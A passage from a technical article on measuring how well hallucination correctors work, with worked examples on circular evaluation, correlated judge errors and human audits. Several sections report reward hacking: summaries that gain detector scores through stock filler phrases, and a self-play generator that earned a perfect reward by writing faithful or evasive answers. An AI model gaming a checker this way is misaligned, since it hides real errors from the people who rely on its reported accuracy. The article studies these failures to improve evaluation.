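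When the check reports some failures, Zhang and colleagues estimate that the true rate could be three to six times higher. With a sensitivity of 0.20, a reported rate of 10% would mean a true rate of 50% if specificity were perfect, or 33% if it were 0.95. They call this an illustration because they didn't measure specificity, and their sensitivity figure is for recurring problems rather than single conversations.

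### What a published rate should include

Good agreement between the detector and human annotators does not make a correction unnecessary. Arawjo found that significance tests on raw judge scores produce too many false positives, and for many measures of agreement on numerical scores the risk was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". A reader needs the figures behind the correction, as in this example based on the strict detector:

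| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| What the rate counts | Answers with at least one statement that the source does not support, out of all answers given |
| Measured rate | 13.5% (270 of 2,000 answers) |
| Corrected rate and method | 5.0%, Rogan-Gladen |
| 95% interval and what it covers | 0.1% to 9.4%, covering both the scored answers and the calibration set |
| Detector's errors, with counts | Sensitivity 80% (80 of 100), specificity 90% (360 of 400), J 0.70 |
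| Origin of the human labels | Which models wrote the answers, when people labelled them, and how the tester chose and weighted them |
| For comparisons between models | Sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, and an interval for the difference that keeps answers to the same prompt paired |
| Detector and its role | Name, version, prompt and threshold, and whether it helped to write, select or correct the answers |

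## Why one detector should not both correct answers and score the correction

A detector's old calibration can fail on a new model or a harder set of documents. The problem is worse when the detector was also used to help determine what the answers contain, as in many systems meant to reduce hallucinations.

### How detectors shape answers

A detector can influence the answers in four ways:

- The system writes several drafts and keeps the one with the best detector score.
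- A corrector, which edits, deletes or replaces parts of an answer to remove hallucinations, revises the answer until the detector stops flagging it.
- The detector labels the examples that developers use to train a corrector, so the corrector learns to change what the detector flags and to leave the rest alone.
- The detector supplies the reward in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model writes many answers and becomes more likely to write the kinds that score well. *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (2023) describes summarisers that learned from an entailment classifier in this way.

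All four favour text that the detector accepts. Most of that text is supported, which is the point of the exercise, but some of it contains hallucinations that the detector misses. Suppose a model hallucinates in a share $\pi$ of its drafts, and the system discards every flagged draft and asks for a new one. With $Se$ for sensitivity and $Sp$ for specificity, the share of accepted drafts that contain a hallucination is:

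$$\frac{\pi(1-Se)}{\pi(1-Se) + (1-\pi)\,Sp}$$

If $\pi$ is 10%, sensitivity is 0.70 and specificity is 0.95, the true hallucination rate after filtering is 3.4%, about two thirds lower than before. But the detector has passed every remaining answer, so the rate it measures is 0%, as it would be for any value of $\pi$.

The 3.4% figure is optimistic because the formula treats all prompts alike. Some sources lead a model to make the same subtle error in every draft. If the detector misses that error, asking for more drafts will not help.

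### A correction that appears perfect

Editing can leave more errors behind. Suppose a model has written 1,000 answers, of which 100 contain hallucinations. The same detector flags 70 of those and 45 of the 900 supported answers. That makes 115 flags, a measured rate of 11.5%. A corrector then edits each flagged answer until the detector passes it, and does not touch the others. People check the results carefully and find the following:

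| Answers | Number | Hallucinated after editing |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated and flagged, then repaired | 40 | 0 |
| Hallucinated and flagged, still wrong but now accepted | 30 | 30 |
| Hallucinated, never flagged | 30 | 30 |
| Supported but flagged, gained an error during editing | 5 | 5 |
| Supported but flagged, still supported | 40 | 0 |
| Supported, never flagged | 855 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 65 |

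The true rate has fallen from 10% to 6.5%, while the detector reports a fall from 11.5% to 0%.

A corrector that tries repeatedly can get failed repairs past the detector. Suppose each attempt has a 30% chance of removing the hallucination. Out of 100 attempts, 30 succeed and 70 fail. The detector accepts about 28 of the successful edits and 21 of the failed ones, so only about 58% of the accepted edits are real repairs. At that rate, 70 accepted edits would include roughly 40 real repairs and 30 failed ones.

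If every answer passed in the end, the detector would report a hallucination rate of 0%, however well or badly the corrector had worked. The true rate would be 3.0% if the corrector had repaired all 70 hallucinated answers and damaged none. It would be 14.5%, higher than before correction, if the corrector had repaired none and damaged all 45 of the supported answers it edited.

Applying the detector's old error rates to the new result doesn't help:

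$$\frac{0 + 0.95 - 1}{0.70 + 0.95 - 1} = \frac{-0.05}{0.65} = -7.7\%$$

A slightly negative rate can come from a small calibration set, as it did in Ravikumar's study of film recommendations. Here, more labels from the original answers would not change the result, because the old calibration no longer applies to the detector. The detector now catches none of the 65 hallucinated answers and passes all 935 supported ones, so its sensitivity is 0, its specificity is 1 and its J is 0.

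A held-out detector, which took no part in the correction, gives a much better estimate. Suppose it has the same sensitivity and specificity as the first detector but makes its mistakes independently. It flags about 45 of the 65 hallucinated answers and 47 of the 935 supported ones, for a measured rate of 9.2%. The usual adjustment turns this into 6.5%, the true rate. This detector would also have measured 11.5% on the original answers, so its measured rate falls by only 2.3 points. Dividing by J gives the true fall of 3.5 points.

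### Detectors with the same blind spots

That result depends on the two detectors making independent mistakes. Suppose instead that the second detector repeats the first one's verdict on a share $c$ of answers and decides independently on the rest. Its sensitivity and specificity on ordinary answers are still 0.70 and 0.95, so a standard test would not reveal the overlap. In this model, $c$ is also the correlation between the two detectors' errors, both among hallucinated answers and among supported ones.

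The first detector passed all 1,000 edited answers, so the second can flag an answer only when it decides independently. Its measured rate is therefore $(1-c)$ times 9.2%:

| Correlation between errors | Rate reported by second detector | Rate after adjustment | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.2% | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| 0.2 | 7.4% | 3.7% | 6.5% |
| 0.4 | 5.5% | 0.8% | 6.5% |
| 0.6 | 3.7% | −2.0% | 6.5% |
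| 1 | 0% | −7.7% | 6.5% |

With a correlation of 0.4, the adjusted rate suggests that the corrector removed more than nine in ten hallucinations, but it actually removed about a third. The second detector is still more useful than the first, because a rate of 5.5% at least shows that some hallucinations remain.

Correlations of this size are realistic. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine language-model judges. A standard formula for correlated votes gives the number of independent judges that would be worth as much as the panel:

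$$\frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.39} \approx 2.2$$

All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the 1,000 test items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items would have been less than one. The judges were assigning labels such as "contradiction", so the exact correlation between their errors may differ when judges check summaries or long answers.

Choosing a stronger judge may not add much independence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more strongly correlated between accurate models and between models that share a developer or base architecture.

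Switching to a different kind of detector may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares general language models with decision models, including Jev, on grading against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors, even at high reasoning effort. Some of those shared errors may come from the human grades used as the reference, since the graders followed unstated conventions and sometimes disagreed with each other.

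### Training against a detector

Ramprasad and Wallace raised detectors' scores by adding filler sentences to summaries, without changing any facts. To find the wording, they looked for word pairs that were unusually common in the highest-scoring summaries, such as "the document discusses". Adding stock phrases like this to the end of a summary raised its scores from SummaC, AlignScore, MiniCheck and a similar detector called UniEval by 0.1 to 0.15 points, about as much as correcting a real error did.

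In one hand-picked example, AlignScore gave a one-sentence summary a score of 0.33. When the researchers added a sentence asserting that the summary agreed with the document, the score rose to 0.76. With a threshold of 0.5, the added sentence would have changed the summary's classification from hallucinated to not hallucinated.

The experiments date from 2024, and the phrases had little effect on the GPT-4o-mini judge. But a simple word count was enough to find them. Reinforcement learning tries many thousands of answers and reinforces whatever scores well, so it can find weaknesses that nobody has thought to look for.

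#### A perfect reward for the wrong behaviour

Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Hallucination Self-Play* while trying to improve a detector. They trained a second model, the generator, to write hallucinations that the detector would miss, then used those as difficult training examples.

Without safeguards, the generator took a shortcut by writing faithful answers, which left the detector with nothing to flag. In a test of 500 outputs, the average reward was a perfect 1.0. The researchers read ten of the outputs and found no hallucinations.

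The researchers fixed this by adding checks that did not depend on the detector's verdict. An output could earn a reward only if it left out the known correct answer or named something that appeared in neither the question nor the source. The generator then started to refuse or give evasive answers, so the researchers added a penalty for those. With the checks and the penalty in place, nine of the ten outputs they read contained hallucinations. The average reward fell to 0.29, and only 91 of the 500 outputs earned a positive reward.

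The samples were tiny, and this generator's task was the opposite of a corrector's. The evasive answers are still a useful warning, because a corrector could also pass a detector by writing text too vague to contain a checkable claim.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, studied reward models, which score answers for how well they match people's preferences. Training a language model to score better on one reward model did not raise its score on another, even though both reward models had learned from the same data. Combining several reward models helped, both in training and in choosing between drafts, but did not remove the errors they all shared.

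*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains mathematically why combining reward models reduces the problem if they have no systematic bias, since their separate errors cancel out. If they share a bias, the language model instead learns to score well on their biased average.

#### The same detector as reward and scorer

*HARPO* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used one detector for both jobs. The researchers first trained a four-billion-parameter detector on RAGTruth's human labels and on examples of good writing, then used it to train other models. An answer with no flagged text received a reward of 1 and could earn a further reward for writing quality. Any other answer received only a penalty equal to the flagged share of its text. A hallucination that the detector missed therefore drew no penalty, and the answer could still earn the writing reward, as the researchers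 acknowledge.

These are the rates for a small model, Qwen3-4B, after different kinds of training. The detector that supplied the rewards also produced all the rates:

| Training | Summaries flagged | Answers to questions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.34% | 3.29% |
| Writing reward only | 24.31% | 2.66% |
| Hallucination reward only | 0.72% | 0.98% |
| Both, using HARPO | 1.08% | 1.02% |

(The summaries are of 831 articles from Vectara's leaderboard. The paper labels this dataset "HHEM", but Vectara's detector of that name did not score them.)

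The rise to 24.31% is easier to trust than the falls, because training for writing quality alone did not reward the model for avoiding flags. After the other two kinds of training, a low rate could mean that the model hallucinated less, learned to write hallucinations the detector misses, or both.

The detector caught only 61% of the hallucinated summaries in RAGTruth's test set, and its published precision implies that it wrongly flagged about 4% of the supported ones. Adjusting the summary hallucination rates for these errors gives 5.6% before training and −5.5% after HARPO. A negative rate is impossible, and is the same warning sign as in the worked example.

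Training may not be the only reason the calibration does not fit, since RAGTruth's answers come from older models and different sources. On the question-answering task, it did not fit even before training. The untrained model's measured rate was 3.29%, already below the detector's false-alarm rate of about 6% on RAGTruth questions.

Yu and colleagues advise readers to keep the shared detector in mind when interpreting the improvements. They also found that training with the hallucination reward alone made summaries shorter, which can by itself lower the answer-level hallucination rate.

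### Vectara's correction model

Vectara has used its detector, HHEM, to score its own corrector. In the blog post with the Angela Bassett example, Vectara describes a model that receives a source and a finished answer, but not the user's question, and rewrites only the parts that seem unsupported. The company ran it on summaries from 15 models on its leaderboard and on three other datasets, and used HHEM-2.1 to measure the factuality rate before and after correction. The corrected summaries had higher rates, with the largest gains for models that started with low rates.

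The summaries from Falcon-7B-Instruct still did not reach a high factuality rate after correction, so the corrector evidently didn't edit each summary until HHEM passed it. Vectara explains that its corrector makes small changes and struggles when most of a summary is unsupported. In one example, the source gives only the genre, director, writer and cast of the film *Easy A*. The original summary was about a student who uses a dating website after her boyfriend leaves her. The corrector removed the boyfriend but kept the student and the website, neither of which is in the source.

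Vectara compared the summaries before and after correction with ROUGE and BERTScore to check that the corrector did not rewrite too much. High scores mean that the corrector changed little, but they don't measure whether its changes were right. Replacing a wrong date with another wrong date would score about as well as replacing it with the correct one.

HHEM could overstate the improvement even if it had no part in building the corrector. Corrections often bring a summary closer to the source's wording. The corrected Bassett summary, for example, almost copies its source. Godbole and Jia found that other detectors miss more errors in text that overlaps heavily with the source, and HHEM may have the same weakness. The RAGTruth results are also hard to interpret because HHEM's open version did poorly on those summaries when Tamber and colleagues tested it.

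#### The figure of 0.9%

In May 2025, Vectara launched a commercial product called the Hallucination Corrector. Its press release (Vectara, 2025) said the product consistently reduced hallucination rates to less than 1% for models with fewer than seven billion parameters. SiliconANGLE's *Vectara launches Hallucination Corrector to increase the reliability of enterprise AI* (2025) gave the figure as about 0.9%. Neither account identifies the detector or the test data used to measure the rate.

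The company's public descriptions answer only some of the questions about HHEM's role:

| Possible role of HHEM | What Vectara has disclosed |
|---|---|
| Scoring the early correction model | HHEM-2.1 scored the summaries before and after |
| Deciding which answers to correct | HHEM can do this in the product |
| Labelling the corrector's training data | Not disclosed |
| Supplying a reward, or choosing the best version of the corrector | Not disclosed |
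| Measuring the rate of about 0.9% | Not disclosed |

The second row rests mainly on a VentureBeat interview with Suleman Kazi, a technical lead at Vectara. He said that HHEM checks the answer first, and the corrector runs if the detected hallucinations exceed a threshold. The press release says only that the corrector "can also work in conjunction with" HHEM.

Vectara wrote in its product announcement that the corrector builds on the company's "established factual consistency checks". That could mean that HHEM helped to train the corrector, or only that Vectara already sold a detector. The documentation page *Hallucination correction* describes HHEM as a separate tool that the corrector complements. The product page *Guardian Agents for Trusted and Scalable AI* gives no further details about HHEM's role or the rate. These sources therefore don't establish whether Vectara trained the corrector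 with HHEM.

Even if HHEM only decided which answers to correct, also using it to measure the result would be a problem. Any hallucination it missed would go unedited, and HHEM would miss it again when scoring the same text. In the worked example, this happens with 30 of the 1,000 answers, so even a perfect corrector could not bring the true rate below 3.0%, though the measured rate could reach zero. This limit would not apply if the corrector examined every answer itself, which the product can also do.

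For a later test, described in Vectara's *HCMBench*, the company used a majority vote of three detectors, one of which was HHEM's open version.

### When the improvement is real

A correction may still have worked even if the measurement of it was circular. In *KG-Guard*, Sawczyn, Bielak and Kajdanowicz (2026) used a detector to guide corrections but measured the results against known correct answers. Their task was to answer questions by choosing entries from a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between entries, such as a link between Canberra and Australia.

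The detector checked each entry that a language model had chosen. If it flagged any, the model received a list of them and tried again. The loop ended when the detector flagged nothing, or after five rounds. These are the shares of questions for which the model chose exactly the right set of entries:

| Benchmark | Before revision | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| WebQSP | 42.8% | 60.4% |
| ComplexWebQuestions | 51.1% | 68.8% |
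| PUGG (Polish) | 45.3% | 62.3% |

Most of the gain came in the first round. But between 31% and 40% of the final answers still contained a wrong entry or were incomplete. A substantial share of questions also reached the five-round limit with at least one entry still flagged.

Sawczyn and colleagues call a question "resolved" when the detector flags nothing, but this does not guarantee a correct answer. For some questions, the right entry was missing from the part of the graph that the model received. For those questions, the loop could end early only if the model gave a wrong answer that the detector missed, or gave no answer.

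*Improving Factuality of Abstractive Summarization via Contrastive Reward Learning* (2023) describes summarisers trained using two automatic factuality scores, BARTScore and DAE. On both test datasets, human evaluators found their summaries more factual than those of a model trained using ROUGE.

In *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026), GPT-5-chat both wrote the answers and judged whether new methods had improved them. A person reviewed 20 trials of one method and agreed that the answers the judge preferred were generally more useful, but found the judge a little too lenient towards wordy answers. The review therefore gives more support to the finding that the method improved the answers than to the measured size of the improvement.

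#### Checking that the loop finished

Running the same detector again is the right way to check that a correction loop worked as intended. If a company doesn't allow flagged answers to reach customers, the final check should find none. If it finds any, the software may have a fault, the loop may have reached its limit, or the corrector may have been unable to produce an answer that the detector wouldn't flag. The company should report the result as the share of answers that passed the final check, not as a factuality rate.

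#### Agreement between several judges

A lower hallucination rate after a correction is better evidence when several judges find it than when only one does, but judges can agree for bad reasons. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) compares two small models for a dental hygiene coach, with five judges checking 200 responses from each model. The share of responses flagged ranged from 3.5% to 39%, depending on the judge and the model. All five flagged more responses from the Qwen model than from the Granite model.

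The five judges' agreement on which model is better is weaker evidence than it seems. Only GPT-6.1 Sol found a clear difference, of 17.5 percentage points. The other four found differences of 1 to 3.5 points, all with intervals that included zero. If the two models were equally good and the judges' errors were independent, all five would still favor the same model about one time in 16. Shared errors would make this more likely.

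Agreement among judges is even less reliable if they tend to make the same errors as the detector that guided the correction. Suppose the corrector in the worked example had repaired only 5 of the 70 flagged hallucinations and added 5 new ones, leaving the true rate at 10%. With a judge whose errors had a correlation of 0.4 with the first detector's, the measured rate would still fall from 11.5% to 6.9%. Five such judges would all show about the same false improvement.

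## Measuring what a correction achieved

A corrector can lower the hallucination rate by repairing unsupported statements or by deleting text, and readers cannot tell which from the rate alone. Mulakkayala and colleagues, at Leiden University, compared deletion with two gentler methods on the RAGTruth test answers. The measured benefit varied greatly with the judge, and all three methods also changed a lot of text that human annotators had considered sound.

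### Delete, replace or rewrite

The pipeline began with the fine-tuned Llama 2 detector that had flagged 916 of the 2,700 answers. Fixed rules split the flagged answers into 7,926 claims, about nine per answer. The verifier, a general language model (Qwen 2.5 32B) working from a prompt, estimated the probability that the source supported each claim. It gave 3,014 claims (38%) a probability below 0.5, and the pipeline sent these for repair.

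The researchers repaired the same claims in three ways:

- **Deletion** removes the claim.
- **Replacement** substitutes the source passage that shares the most words with the claim. If that passage fails a check, the pipeline deletes the claim.
- **Rewriting** has a smaller Qwen model rewrite the claim. If the new version fails the check, the pipeline tries replacement, then deletion.

The check looks for numbers, dates and names that are not in the source, and the verifier scores the new text again. The same model therefore chose the claims to repair and approved the repairs.

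In one example, an answer said that a woman "was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison". The source gave the possible prison term but not the arrest date. Deletion removed both claims, while rewriting produced "She could face 15 years in prison", which kept the supported claim.

However, rewriting often failed. Of the 3,014 claims, the pipeline accepted rewrites for 913 and source passages for 459, and deleted the other 1,642. The results for rewriting therefore come from a system that still deletes more than half of the claims it tries to repair.

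### Three judges, one order and very different sizes

Three models then judged the complete answers before and after repair. One was Qwen 2.5 32B, now acting as a judge, and the others were Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 2 27B. The researchers had fixed the prompts, the threshold and the main comparisons before calculating any results.

This table shows the share of the 916 answers that each judge flagged, with the drop in percentage points in brackets. Some figures are calculated from the published differences.

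| Judge | No repair | Deletion | Replacement | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 93.6% | 54.4% (39.2) | 61.9% (31.7) | 65.2% (28.4) |
| Llama | 91.4% | 65.3% (26.1) | 69.1% (22.3) | 70.5% (20.9) |
| Gemma | 99.2% | 95.0% (4.3) | 96.4% (2.8) | 97.7% (1.5) |
| Text kept | 100% | 64% | about 75% | 80% |

Deletion produced the largest drop and rewriting the smallest under all three judges, although the gap between replacement and rewriting could be due to chance under the Llama judge. But the drop from deletion was nine times as large under Qwen (39 points) as under Gemma (4 points), and the drop from rewriting was more than 18 times as large. A company that tested deletion with only one judge could have reported either figure.

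The agreement on the order is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the order matches the length of the repaired answers, and shorter answers give a judge fewer claims to flag. Separating the effect of length from that of better support would have required a comparison in which the pipeline deleted the same number of claims at random.

### Why the verifier's own model found the largest drop

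The Qwen judge, which is the same model as the verifier, measured the largest improvement. This would happen if a model misses the same errors when it approves a repair and when it scores the result. But the judges also differed in how well they could tell hallucinated answers from clean ones, which could produce the same pattern.

RAGTruth's annotators had found hallucinations in 740 of the 916 answers and none in the other 176. These are the judges' results on the same answers before any repair, calculated from the published rates:

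| Judge | Hallucinated answers flagged (of 740) | Clean answers flagged (of 176) | Youden's J | Expected drop from perfect repair | Measured drop from deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 726 (98%) | 131 (74%) | 0.24 | 19.1 points | 39.2 points |
| Llama | 699 (94%) | 138 (78%) | 0.16 | 13.0 points | 26.1 points |
| Gemma | 737 (99.6%) | 172 (98%) | 0.02 | 1.5 points | 4.3 points |

The expected drop is how far a judge's flag rate would fall if a corrector made every answer clean and the judge's false-alarm rate stayed the same. Qwen would then flag 74% of the answers, down from 93.6%. Gemma flags nearly everything, so its rate could barely fall, and its small drop is weak evidence about circularity.

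Llama is the more useful comparison. Qwen's J and its measured drop from deletion are both about 1.5 times Llama's, so the difference in J could explain the whole gap between the two judges without any circularity. Circularity is still possible, because the J values rest on only 176 clean answers and the Llama judge may miss some of the same errors as Qwen.

A better test would repair the answers again with Llama as the verifier. If the Llama judge then measured the largest drop, that would be strong evidence that models favour repairs they have approved.

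In the last two columns, the measured drops are at least twice as large as a perfect repair should have produced. Shorter answers may explain much of this excess. Suppose the Qwen judge wrongly flags each supported claim independently, at a constant rate. A false-alarm rate of 74% on answers with 8.7 claims then implies a rate of about 15% per claim. Deletion left an average of 5.4 claims, which would lower the answer-level false-alarm rate to about 57%, close to the 54% that Qwen flagged. This calculation is rough because the clean answers may have been shorter than average to begin with.

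RAGTruth's labels may also be part of the explanation. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) relabelled 2,675 of the test answers and found 1.68 times as many hallucination cases as the original annotators. It also cites an earlier project that relabelled 408 answers and raised the number of marked passages from 86 to 865. If the original annotators missed that many, some of the 176 "clean" answers contained real hallucinations that the pipeline could remove. Two of the RT4CHART researchers did the paper's relabelling while developing their own detector, so an independent check would be useful.

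### Damaged answers and missed answers

The verifier flagged 86% of the claims that overlapped a human-marked hallucination. It also flagged 1,549 claims that the annotators had not marked, so its precision was only 0.40.

As a result, the pipeline edited 83.5% of the answers that the annotators considered clean (147 of 176). Deletion removed an average of 2.7 claims from each edited answer. Some of these edits were probably right, since the annotators seem to have missed many hallucinations. Mulakkayala and colleagues conclude that they cannot tell from their data how many edits improved the answers and how many damaged them.

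With a threshold of 0.1 instead of 0.5, the verifier would have sent 451 fewer unmarked claims to repair but missed 83 more of the marked ones. A single threshold also did not suit every task, since 0.5 sent half of the claims in question answering to repair but only a third of those in summaries.

Needless editing also occurs in other correction tasks. *CLFEC* (2026), on error correction in Chinese professional writing, reports that unnecessary changes by language models were most common in texts that had no errors. The models often adjusted the style even when the prompt explicitly limited them to correcting real errors.

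The pipeline also left unchanged 203 of the 943 answers in which RAGTruth's annotators had found hallucinations, because the first detector did not flag them. Even if it had repaired every other answer perfectly, 7.5% of all 2,700 answers would still have contained hallucinations. The judges did not score the unflagged answers, so the 39-point drop applies only to the flagged third of the test set. Averaged over the whole set, the drop is about 13 points.

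#### A human audit of a corrector

People can determine whether an edit was an improvement. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) did this for a medical system in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*. GPT-5.4 answered 160 cardiology questions from memory. GPT-4.1-mini then checked each claim against passages from European treatment guidelines, and GPT-5.4 rewrote the claims that GPT-4.1-mini refuted, in up to three rounds. Three runs under each of four search settings produced 1,920 final answers.

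The researchers checked all 606 claims that the verifier refuted in the first round. They found 284 true hallucinations (47%) and 235 verifier mistakes (39%). The remaining 87 agreed with another source or another version of a guideline. A strict source-only definition would count those as hallucinations too.

Some of the verifier's mistakes led to new errors. Many of the 606 refutations concerned the same claim in different runs. Counting each claim once, the verifier refuted 75 correct claims, and rewriting turned 15 of them into errors.

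The researchers counted 49 genuine errors in the final answers, 17 of which the correction had introduced. These errors affected 32 of the 1,920 answers, or 1.7%. But the count includes only claims the verifier still refuted at the end, so it leaves out every error the verifier accepted.

To estimate how many errors the verifier had missed, a clinician reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing any model's verdict, and found five errors. The sample was chosen to include 11 claims that a second judge had disputed. After weighting, the estimated error rate is 3.2% (95% interval 0.7% to 6.7%). This implies about 450 wrong claims among the 14,274 that the verifier had accepted, roughly nine times the 49 errors behind the 1.7% figure. The estimate is approximate, because one clinician did all the expert reviewing and later rewriting may have changed some of the accepted claims, but it still shows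 that a final count based on a corrector's own verifier can omit many errors.

### Kept text and lost meaning

The share of text that survives a correction is a poor measure of the information the reader still has. In the Leiden experiment, one answer described a restaurant's ambiance as "classy and casual, with upscale and trendy elements". The verifier judged this unsupported, and the replacement method substituted a source passage on a different subject: "the menu is too scattered and overwhelming."

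The new sentence is fully supported, so it lowers the hallucination rate. It also counts as kept text, because it fills the place of the old sentence. But the reader now gets an unrelated complaint about the menu instead of the description of the ambiance.

Deletion has a simpler problem, which is that an empty answer contains no hallucinations. A corrector can therefore reach almost any hallucination rate by deleting enough. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested a method that makes this trade explicitly:

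1. The system scores each claim by how closely it matches a retrieved document that is relevant to the question.
2. On a set of labelled examples, it finds the threshold at which a target share of answers, such as 95%, would have only supported claims left.
3. It deletes every claim below that threshold from new answers. An answer with no claims left counts as fully supported.

The test of the filtering method used two language models and three sets of 60 questions. Without filtering, 56–76% of the answers were fully supported. With filtering at a 95% target, the figure rose to 96–97%. However, the method kept only 4–31% of the claims and left 49–90% of the answers empty.

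Counting empty answers as successes can hide a high hallucination rate in the rest. Suppose 96% of answers count as fully supported, but only 10% still contain any claims. The 4% that fail must be among that 10%, so 40% of the answers that contain claims have at least one unsupported claim. Dividing by the number of answers that contain claims, instead of the number of prompts, avoids this problem.

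Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, propose several measures to report alongside the rate. One is the share of answers that are not empty. Another, conditional sufficient correctness, starts with the answers that originally contained enough correct information to answer the question, and gives the share that still do after filtering. This is especially useful for testing a corrector because information missing from the original answer does not lower its score.

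### HCMBench and the news summaries

HCMBench, Vectara's open-source toolkit for testing correctors, runs a corrector on answers from four public datasets, including RAGTruth and FaithBench, and scores the results with one or more detectors. Its "identity" corrector returns every answer unchanged, which gives a baseline for each detector. A ROUGE score measures only how much the corrector changed each answer.

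Vectara used the toolkit to test two versions of its own corrector, using a majority vote of the open version of HHEM, MiniCheck and a Llama 3.3 70B judge. Both versions did much better than the identity baseline. The vote means that HHEM, Vectara's own detector, cannot determine a result alone, though the three detectors may still share errors.

The published results also don't include human labels for the corrected answers. RAGTruth and FaithBench have human labels for the original answers, so Vectara could have used them to report how often its corrector changed clean answers.

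In *Correcting Hallucinations in News Summaries*, Vladika, Soydemir and Matthes (2025) compared corrected texts with human-written summaries instead. They used 819 news summaries from SummEdits, a benchmark built by altering names and relationships in correct summaries. They corrected these with CoVe and RARR, two methods that generate questions about a summary, look for answers and revise the text. A reference summary helps to measure completeness, because a corrected text that had lost half its facts would no longer match it.

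With Bing search results, RARR's summaries scored 69 out of 100 for overall quality from a language-model judge, and CoVe's scored 49. Twenty-five graduate students who rated ten examples also scored RARR higher, at 0.68 out of 1 compared with 0.54 for CoVe.

CoVe made much larger changes and sometimes added confusion. One summary reported the arrest of the founder of Ozy Media, a digital start-up. CoVe's version said he had been arrested, then said there was no information about the arrest.

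RARR did better than CoVe, but these results don't show whether either method improved the summaries, because the main results include no scores for the uncorrected texts. An altered summary may differ from its reference by only two or three words, so it could score well on similarity without any correction. HCMBench's identity corrector would have provided the missing scores.

Both methods got their highest quality scores when they used the original news article as evidence instead of web search. Using the original article is also the condition closest to grounded generation.

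### A protocol for testing a corrector

#### Before the run

The tester should choose the judges, prompts, thresholds and comparisons before seeing any corrected answers. Each judge should first be tested on human-labelled answers, a step that would have ruled out Gemma in the Leiden experiment. The test of the corrector should include an unchanged copy of every answer and, if the corrector deletes text, a version with the same number of claims deleted at random.

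Several runs catch more hallucinations than one. In the cardiology audit, a single run flagged 36–41% of the confirmed hallucinations, while three runs together flagged 71–80%.

#### A held-out judge from another family

At least one judge should belong to a different model family than the verifier and the corrector, and should play no part in choosing or approving edits. The tester can run this judge and the verifier on the same labelled answers to see how often they make the same mistakes.

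In *FactCorrector*, Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues (2026) describe a corrector that keeps a revision only if a program called FactReasoner scores it higher than the previous version. They then used FactReasoner to measure the improvement, and using the same program for both steps is a practice to avoid.

#### Fresh human labels

People label a random sample of the final answers without knowing which ones the corrector edited. The sample has to include answers that the detector never flagged.

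Suppose a corrector has worked on 916 flagged answers and left 1,784 others alone, as in the Leiden experiment. Annotators check 200 from each group and find hallucinations in 50 of the corrected answers and 23 of the untouched ones. Scaled to the full groups, that is about 229 corrected and 205 untouched answers with hallucinations, or 16.1% of all answers. If the annotators had checked only the corrected answers, they would have missed almost half of the remaining hallucinated answers.

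Testers can use some extra labels on claims where the verifier and the held-out judge disagree, as long as they weight those labels correctly. In the cardiology audit, 3 of the 11 disputed claims were wrong, compared with 2 of the 89 others.

#### Paired comparisons

Because the corrector starts from the same answers, the tester can compare each answer with its own earlier version. Only answers whose label changes affect the difference. Let $b$ be the number that went from hallucinated to clean, $c$ the number that went from clean to hallucinated, and $n$ the total. The change in the rate and its 95% margin of error are:

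$$\frac{b-c}{n} \;\pm\; 1.96 \times \frac{\sqrt{\,b + c - (b-c)^2/n\,}}{n}$$

In the earlier example with 1,000 answers, the corrector repaired 40 hallucinated answers and damaged 5 clean ones. The hallucination rate fell by 3.5 points, with a margin of error of 1.3 points. Treating the two sets of answers as unrelated samples would have given a margin of 2.4 points.

Mulakkayala and colleagues used McNemar's test, which gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as 40 to 5 if repairs and new errors were equally likely. That probability is less than one in ten million.

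#### Completeness and damage

Annotators compare each edited answer with its original and record whether the edited version still contains enough to answer the question, and whether it has lost a correct fact, gained an error or become vaguer. In the cardiology audit, the verifier refuted 75 correct claims, and 17 of them were kept only in a weaker form.

A separate set of answers that need no correction makes damage easier to see. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues included 100 true claims for this purpose, each with evidence both for and against it.

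A full report on the 1,000-answer example might look like this, with invented figures for completeness:

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Hallucination rate from human labels | 10.0% before, 6.5% after |
| Paired difference | Fall of 3.5 points (95% interval 2.2 to 4.8) |
| Hallucinated answers | 40 repaired, 30 edited but still wrong, 30 never edited |
| Clean answers edited | 45 of 900 (5%) |
| Damage to those 45 | 5 gained an error, 12 lost a correct fact |
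| Answers that still contain enough to answer the question | 846 of the 870 that did before (97%) |
| Answers left empty | 0 |
| Held-out judge | Name, version, prompt, sensitivity and specificity on corrected answers |
| Verifier | Name, version, threshold and share of final answers that passed its check |
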